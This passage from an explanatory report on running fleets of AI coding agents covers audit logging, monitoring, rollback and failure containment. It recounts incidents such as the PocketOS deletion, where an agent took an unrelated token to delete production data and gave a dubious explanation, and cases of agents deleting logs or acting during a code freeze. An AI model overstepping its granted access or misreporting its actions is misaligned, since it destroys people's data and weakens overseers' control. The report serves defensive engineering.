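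The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. Some came from companies with a stake in the outcome. SpruceID, which builds identity software, says in its *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026) that such systems can be adapted for agents. In November 2026, NCCoE, the NIST centre in charge, still listed the project as "Soliciting Comments" on its web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. (The page now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the paper used "AI".) The centre had published a summary of the responses but not a draft project description. The planned guide, with a working example built from commercial products, is further off.

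### Too many records to read

Agents' logs can grow quickly because a model usually receives the whole conversation again at every step. Suppose a session has 45 steps and each adds 5 KB of text. Saving the full input every time takes

5 × (1 + 2 + … + 45) = 5,175 KB,

while saving each new piece once takes 225 KB. For 1,000 sessions a day, that is about 5.2 GB or 0.2 GB. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also note that these logs are often repetitive, and recommend storage methods that save space without losing important information.

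People's time is a tighter limit than disk space. At the average rate for GitHub's cloud agent, those 1,000 sessions would make about 45,600 tool calls. Reading each call for ten seconds would take about 127 hours, so a program has to filter most of the log and select what people see.

Harmful actions are rare, so most of the program's alarms will probably be false. If one call in 10,000 is harmful and the program is as accurate as Claude Code's auto mode, only about four of its 186 alarms a day would be real. A person could check them all, but might grow careless, as people do with permission prompts.

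The six-agency guidance suggests reviewing high-risk cases first, such as those where an agent triggered a safeguard or a person refused an action. It also recommends comparing what an agent said it would do with what it did. This might catch an agent that reports "cleaned up temporary files" after deleting another team's cache.

A model that reads logs will also read any malicious text in them, which is why Anthropic calls investigation tools an attack surface. The model should therefore be able to raise an alarm but not change or delete anything.

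### METR's doubts about monitoring at Anthropic

Anthropic probably has more experience than most companies in monitoring its own agents. Its August 2026 *Risk Report* describes automated monitoring that checks agents' activity afterwards, and measures that can block an action, such as sandboxes, classifiers and pull request reviews. The report argues that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend.

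In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, not because Anthropic's safeguards or training would prevent it. They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

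Jurkovic and colleagues based their fairly brief review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and didn't test the monitoring themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The review concerns catastrophic harm, so it doesn't show how often the monitoring would miss a leaked key or a deleted branch. A company should test its own monitoring before relying on it, for instance by having an agent carry out harmless imitations of forbidden actions and counting how many the monitor reports.

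### Privacy and retention

A record detailed enough for an investigation contains source code, customers' bug reports and many details of how employees work. It can also contain credentials that an agent printed by accident. Tracekit Box records the name of each secret and the site that received it, but never the secret itself. A company can remove known secrets from other text before saving it, and limit who can read full conversations.

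The company may not be able to get a missing conversation from its suppliers. Amplifying reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have agreed with Cursor not to retain data, and that Cursor stores no code in its Privacy Mode, the default for enterprise teams. This protects customers' code, but a customer who wants a full record has to keep its own.

Removing a record from a hash chain breaks the chain, so a company that may have to delete personal data usually stores the text separately and puts only its hash in the chain. It can then delete the text while the chain stays valid. The hash should also cover a random value that is stored and deleted with the text. Otherwise, someone could confirm a guess about a short message by hashing the guess.

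The six-agency guidance doesn't set a retention period. One reasonable arrangement is to keep the short fields, such as the session, requester and approval, for as long as the code is in use, and the full text for a few months. If someone discovered the double charges a year later, the investigator could still trace the line to Dana's request. The README would still be in Git, but a web page that the agent had read might be lost.

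## How are failures stopped from spreading and then undone?

Tracing a bad change back to its session takes time, and meanwhile other agents may build on the change or repeat the mistake. Some mistakes, such as deleting a database, do all their damage in seconds. An organisation running many agents therefore has to decide beforehand how far a mistake can spread and how to reverse it.

### How often do rare mistakes happen?

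Suppose each session has a probability p of making a destructive mistake, and one session's mistake makes another's no more likely. The chance of at least one mistake in N sessions is

1 − (1 − p)^N

because (1 − p)^N is the chance that every session avoids one. If p is 1 in 10,000 and the fleet runs 2,000 sessions a day, the chance is about 18% on any one day and 99.8% over 30 days. On average, the fleet would make six such mistakes a month.

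The value of p is illustrative, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. Halving p still leaves a 95% chance of at least one mistake in a month. To reduce that chance to 5%, p would have to be about 1 in 1.2 million, and an operator would need millions of sessions to verify a rate that low.

The formula also assumes that sessions fail independently. But a fault in a shared model, prompt or sandbox image, like a malicious input, can affect many sessions at once. Suppose that on one day in 1,000, a faulty prompt makes a tenth of the day's 2,000 sessions destructive, and that nothing goes wrong on other days. The average is still 0.2 mistakes a day, but the bad days are much worse:

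| | Independent mistakes | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average mistakes per day | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Days with at least one mistake | 18% | 0.1% |
| Days with five or more mistakes | About 1 in 440,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Mistakes on the worst day in 1,000 | About 3 | 200 |

Real fleets probably have both kinds of mistake. If ρ is the correlation between any two sessions, the variance of the daily number of mistakes is

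Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

With 2,000 sessions, a correlation of 0.01 between failures makes the variance in the number of failures 21 times as large as it would be if they were independent. A team that can easily repair three mistakes in a day may have no plan for repairing 200.

Using models from several companies helps less than one might hope, because their errors are correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, but also between more accurate models, even when different companies made them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and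 Gemini, though part of that correlation is unavoidable because surprising events cause errors in every forecaster's predictions. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers can overstate how diverse a system is. These studies looked at answers and forecasts, so they don't give a value of ρ for coding agents.

### The PocketOS deletion

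PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion of its database to 24 April 2026. The founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes what happened:

1. One agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing.
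2. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the disk that holds a database, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.
3. It looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created this token to manage web domains, but it also allowed deletions.
4. It sent a single `volumeDelete` request. Railway's API didn't ask for confirmation, and the volume held production data, meaning the live data that customers were using.

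The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the volume's backups. The next morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping them rebuild the rest from payment records, calendars and emails.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, which may or may not be the real reason. The agent also quoted an instruction not to run destructive Git commands unless the user asked, but nothing outside the model enforced that instruction.

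Crane and Railway agree about the request but not about what made it possible. Crane blames Cursor for advertising safeguards that failed, and Railway for tokens with unlimited access, deletion without confirmation, and backups stored with the data. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the company did offer narrower tokens, but its setup process didn't make the choice obvious, and the easiest path produced a token with full access. Volumes deleted through the dashboard could be recovered for 48 hours, but the agent had used an older API route that skipped this recovery window.

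The accounts of the recovery differ mainly because Crane wrote first. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could get the data back. It turned out that Railway keeps off-site "disaster backups" for every customer, and the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes Crane's confirmation on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, apparently all of it.

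Other customers could not have relied on this. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), about a volume deleted on 13 April, a Railway employee says that deletion through the API is immediate and permanent.

### Other destructive incidents

In February 2026, Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources and records them in a "state file". Grigorev explains in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (2026) that the state file was on an old computer, so Terraform treated the existing system as missing and began to create duplicates.

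Grigorev told Claude to delete the duplicates, then gave it an archive from the old computer to compare them with. Claude put the old state file in place and ran `terraform destroy`, which deleted everything listed in the file, including an online course platform's database, with two and a half years of students' work, and its automatic snapshots. AWS found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. Claude had earlier advised keeping the two projects separate, but Grigorev had combined them to save perhaps $5–10 a month.

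Four people told the Financial Times that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes that led to an outage at the company in December 2025, according to The Decoder. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted a service for 13 hours. Amazon instead blames a misconfigured role that could have caused the same problem with any tool, and says the outage affected only a cost-tracking tool in one of its 39 regions.

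Both explanations can be true, because the agent chose the action and the role allowed it. *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (Hart, 2026) adds that Kiro normally needs two people's approval but had its operator's permissions. Amazon now requires a colleague's review for production access. Amazon denies employees' reports of a second outage, but Fortune (2026) relays a report that an internal document cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" in a "trend of incidents" before someone removed the reference.

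Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, retells a developer's Reddit post about Claude Opus 5. The agent gave a database tool the address of the live database instead of a disposable one. The tool reset all 22 tables, and backups restored only part of the data.

Agents can also do damage by spending money. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, passes on a case from Google Cloud and Mandiant in which an accounting agent kept retrying after it hit a corrupted value. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs*, gives the clearest case with many agents. One Codex prompt asking for user interface checks reportedly started 826 further tasks, some on unrelated parts of the system. This account comes from a small AI news site, so its details may be unreliable.

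| Incident | Agents involved | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, December 2025 | One | A cost-tracking service interrupted for 13 hours |
| Course platform, February 2026 | One | Database and snapshots deleted; restored after 24 hours |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | One | Database and volume backups deleted; recovered within days |
| Personal website, July 2026 | One | 22 tables reset; partly restored |
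| Accounting agent, reported September 2026 | One | About $50,000 spent in under an hour |
| Codex prompt, July 2026 | A fleet of 826 tasks | An estimated $78,000 spent; most logs deleted |

### How reliable is the count of 188 cases?

News stories can't show how common these failures are. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) tried to count them for the data security company Cyera. They collected 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, had Claude Opus 4.7 select and group the relevant ones, and reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 verified cases, including the 188 that Cyera highlights.

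The figure of 188 isn't very reliable. The study uses it in one place for cases in which an agent caused harm without an outside attacker, and in another for cases involving production systems. The study's categories add up to 218, which matches neither total. Some cases involve stalled robotaxis, not coding agents. Three incidents listed as separate each cost $47,000, so some may be retellings of the same event. Crane had announced the recovery of PocketOS's data a month before Halamish and Tokarev wrote that some of it was permanently lost.

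The study is still useful as a collection of ways that agents fail. Its largest group is 65 cases in which agents, mostly coding agents, deleted data or code. It doesn't separate single agents from fleets, and it can't give a failure rate because nobody knows how many sessions ended without harm.

### Keeping one mistake small

PocketOS's agent could reach production from a staging task. Separate production accounts prevent this, as long as no machine the agents use has a production credential. An agent that confuses the two systems then gets an error message. Its changes can reach production only after they merge and a separate deployment system releases them. However, the agents can't investigate a live fault directly.

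Delayed deletion helps when a destructive request has already gone through. The service hides the data immediately but erases it only after a waiting period. A week after PocketOS lost its data, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced a 48-hour delay for volumes deleted through its API. The agent's token must not be able to shorten the delay.

This protects only what the service itself deletes. In another support thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer had deleted tables by running a command inside the database. Railway replied that the situation was very different from PocketOS's because the volume still existed.

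Undoing a failure also depends on someone noticing it in time. Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* reports that OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, but OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside its own systems only on 19 July. By then, a 48-hour window for undoing changes would have been closed for days.

Backups can restore deleted data, but Crane and Grigorev both lost their backups along with their databases. At least one copy should be in an account where the agents have no authority. A separate storage service may not be enough. A contributor to the Railway thread *What are best practices for backing up the production data?* notes that a storage bucket inside a project disappears if someone deletes the project.

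Grigorev now keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage. Every night, a program restores the latest backup to a new database and runs a simple query on it. This tests the whole recovery process and leaves a recent copy of the database ready to start. Restoring from a nightly backup can still lose up to a day of data, so a busy service needs more frequent backups.

### Stopping a mistake from repeating

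A spending limit has to stop an agent that keeps trying, because a warning on a dashboard does nothing until someone reads it. The accounting agent made more than 15,000 calls at roughly $3.30 each, so a limit of 500 calls would have stopped it after about $1,700. A fleet also needs a total budget and a limit on how many agents one task can start. Otherwise, 826 agents can each stay within their own allowance and still run up a very large bill together. Rate limits can restrict dangerous actions in a similar way, for example by allowing the whole fleet only one deletion an hour without a person's approval.

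An automatic pause, which engineers often call a circuit breaker, addresses a fault that affects many agents. It monitors a measure such as the share of sessions with failed tests, and stops new work when that share rises too far. This is usually faster than waiting for a person. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey commissioned by the security vendor Zenity, organisations reported taking hours or even days to detect and respond to agent incidents.

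The measure that triggers a pause should reflect real harm. Cursor's browser project tolerated small errors because other agents soon fixed them, and pausing for each one would have stopped the project. A deleted database should trigger a pause the first time it happens, though even that wouldn't have helped PocketOS, because a single call did all the damage.

Staged release means trying a new model, prompt or image on a few agents before giving it to the rest. Suppose a new prompt makes 10% of sessions fail. Trying it on 20 sessions first would cause two failures on average, with an 88% chance of at least one. Giving it to all 2,000 sessions at once would cause about 200. But if the prompt made only one session in 1,000 fail, the trial would have a 2% chance of revealing the fault. Staged release therefore protects best against faults that affect many sessions, which cause the worst days.

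Revoking a session's token stops a running agent from making further requests with it, but can't cancel a request that a service has already accepted.

### Stopping a fleet mid-task

Suppose a new prompt, version 38, wrongly tells a fleet that all prices are stored in cents. Three hundred agents are working from it, and 40 of their changes have merged by the time the failures trigger a pause. The operator could then proceed like this:

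1. **Halt new work.** The orchestrator stops starting sessions, the merge queue stops merging, and automations that start agents are switched off.
2. **Revoke tokens.** Agents that are still running can no longer push code or change other services. The operator lists any operation that was half finished, such as a database update.
3. **Preserve evidence.** The orchestrator suspends and saves the machines instead of deleting them, and copies the logs to storage that the agents can't change.
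4. **Find affected changes.** The audit trail shows which sessions used version 38 and which commits they made. The search also has to cover later changes that depend on those commits, as well as shared notes, caches and saved machines.
5. **Revert in dependency order.** If change B uses a function that change A added, the operator reverts B before A. The tests run again on the combined result.
6. **Restart a few agents.** They use the previous prompt and work on low-risk tasks. The operator adds more only while the failure rate stays normal.

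Software has to enforce a halt to agents' changes. In July 2025, one of Replit's agents deleted a live company database during a declared code freeze (Fortune, 2025). The freeze was meant to prevent changes to production, but the agent could still make them.

Undoing an agent's edit can also erase work people have done since. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) tested this by having a program edit a file, adding a later edit by someone else, and then trying to undo the first edit. Restoring the whole file from a saved copy erased the later edit in all four versions of the test. A three-way merge, the method Git uses to combine branches, removed only the first edit when the two were in separate paragraphs. When both edits changed the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to decide.

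Git commands can have the same problem. In another of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, a contributor committed work after the agent did. An undo command that went back one commit removed the contributor's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. An operator should instead give the exact commit to `git revert`, which adds a new commit that reverses it. If a lot of later work depends on a faulty change, correcting the code may be safer than reverting the change.

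Actions outside Git need their own undo steps. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system that prepares a compensating action for each step and runs these actions in reverse order after a failure. Another system keeps a stack of everything the agent has done. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores an agent's conversation and sandbox together but keeps a memory of the failed attempt so the agent can learn from it. That memory would be a risk if a malicious input had caused the failure.

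Rollback tools are still uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep information between sessions, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. None of these sources tested recovering a whole fleet of agents.

### What can't be reverted

*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's context, which software can always cut back to an earlier point, from its effects on the world. Waghmare and Sufi sort those effects into five classes:

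| Class | What recovery takes | Example from a fleet |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Reading a file |
| Restorable | Putting back the recorded earlier state | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
| Compensable | A known further action at a limited cost | Starting an unwanted server, then removing it and paying for its use |
| Hard to recover | A person or an outside process | Removing a colleague's access |
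| Irreversible | No recovery is possible | Sending private data to a stranger |

Waghmare and Sufi's draft list classes 115 of 536 agent tools as irreversible. The ratings are judgements, and when one of the two reviewed 148 of them, only 75 stayed the same.

Leaked data is the clearest case of a failure that can't be fully undone. An operator can delete the public copy and replace a leaked password so that the old one stops working, but can't take back source code or customer records that a stranger has already seen. Sent emails and downloaded packages also stay with whoever received them.

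How to undo a database migration is less obvious. Suppose one of the version 38 agents multiplied every stored price by 100 and removed the old column. Reverting the code brings back a program that needs the removed column. Restoring last night's backup recovers the column but loses today's orders. Dividing every price by 100 might work, unless other programs have since added correct prices.

Engineers reduce this risk by migrating the database in stages. They add the new column, have the program write to both the old and new columns, and remove the old one only after the new version has proved reliable. Until then, they can return to the old version without losing data.

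Checking that a database matches its original state isn't enough to verify an undo, because the undo may have deleted someone else's data. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, a program created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the undo step deleted the table. The database matched its original state exactly, but the other person's row was gone.

### The cost of false alarms

An automatic pause can itself cause an outage, since it stops every healthy agent along with the faulty ones. How often this happens depends on where the operator sets the threshold. Suppose 5% of sessions normally fail their tests, and the orchestrator checks each batch of 100. At 2,000 sessions a day, it makes 20 checks. The table compares three thresholds, assuming that ordinary failures are independent:

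| Pause when a batch has | Average time between false alarms | Chance that the first full batch catches a rise to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more failures | About 2 days | 99.8% |
| 13 or more failures | About 34 days | 97% |
| 16 or more failures | Almost 4 years | 87% |

Thirteen looks reasonable here. Real failures would trigger more false alarms than the table shows, because they come in clusters for harmless reasons, such as a package registry outage.

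Pausing the fleet is worthwhile if the chance that the alarm is real exceeds C/H, where C is the cost of the pause and H is the damage it would avoid if the alarm is real. An hour's pause delays about 83 sessions, so if each delay costs $20, the pause costs about $1,660. If a real fault would cause $50,000 of damage, pausing is worthwhile even if only one alarm in 30 is real.

This leaves out the effect on people, who may begin restarting the fleet without checking first. Requiring approval before each risky action has the same weakness. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to recorded runs by single agents and found that the rules would have triggered 1,904 approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs, or about 1.57 per run. At that rate, 2,000 sessions a day would produce about 3,150 requests. A simpler rule that required approval for everything except reads produced almost as many.

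A false alarm interrupts less work if the orchestrator stops only part of the fleet. For example, if only the agents on prompt version 38 are failing, the orchestrator can pause those and let the others continue. If the cause is unclear, it can block merges and access to outside services while agents keep working in their sandboxes. Their finished changes wait in a queue, and the operator can discard them if the alarm turns out to be real.
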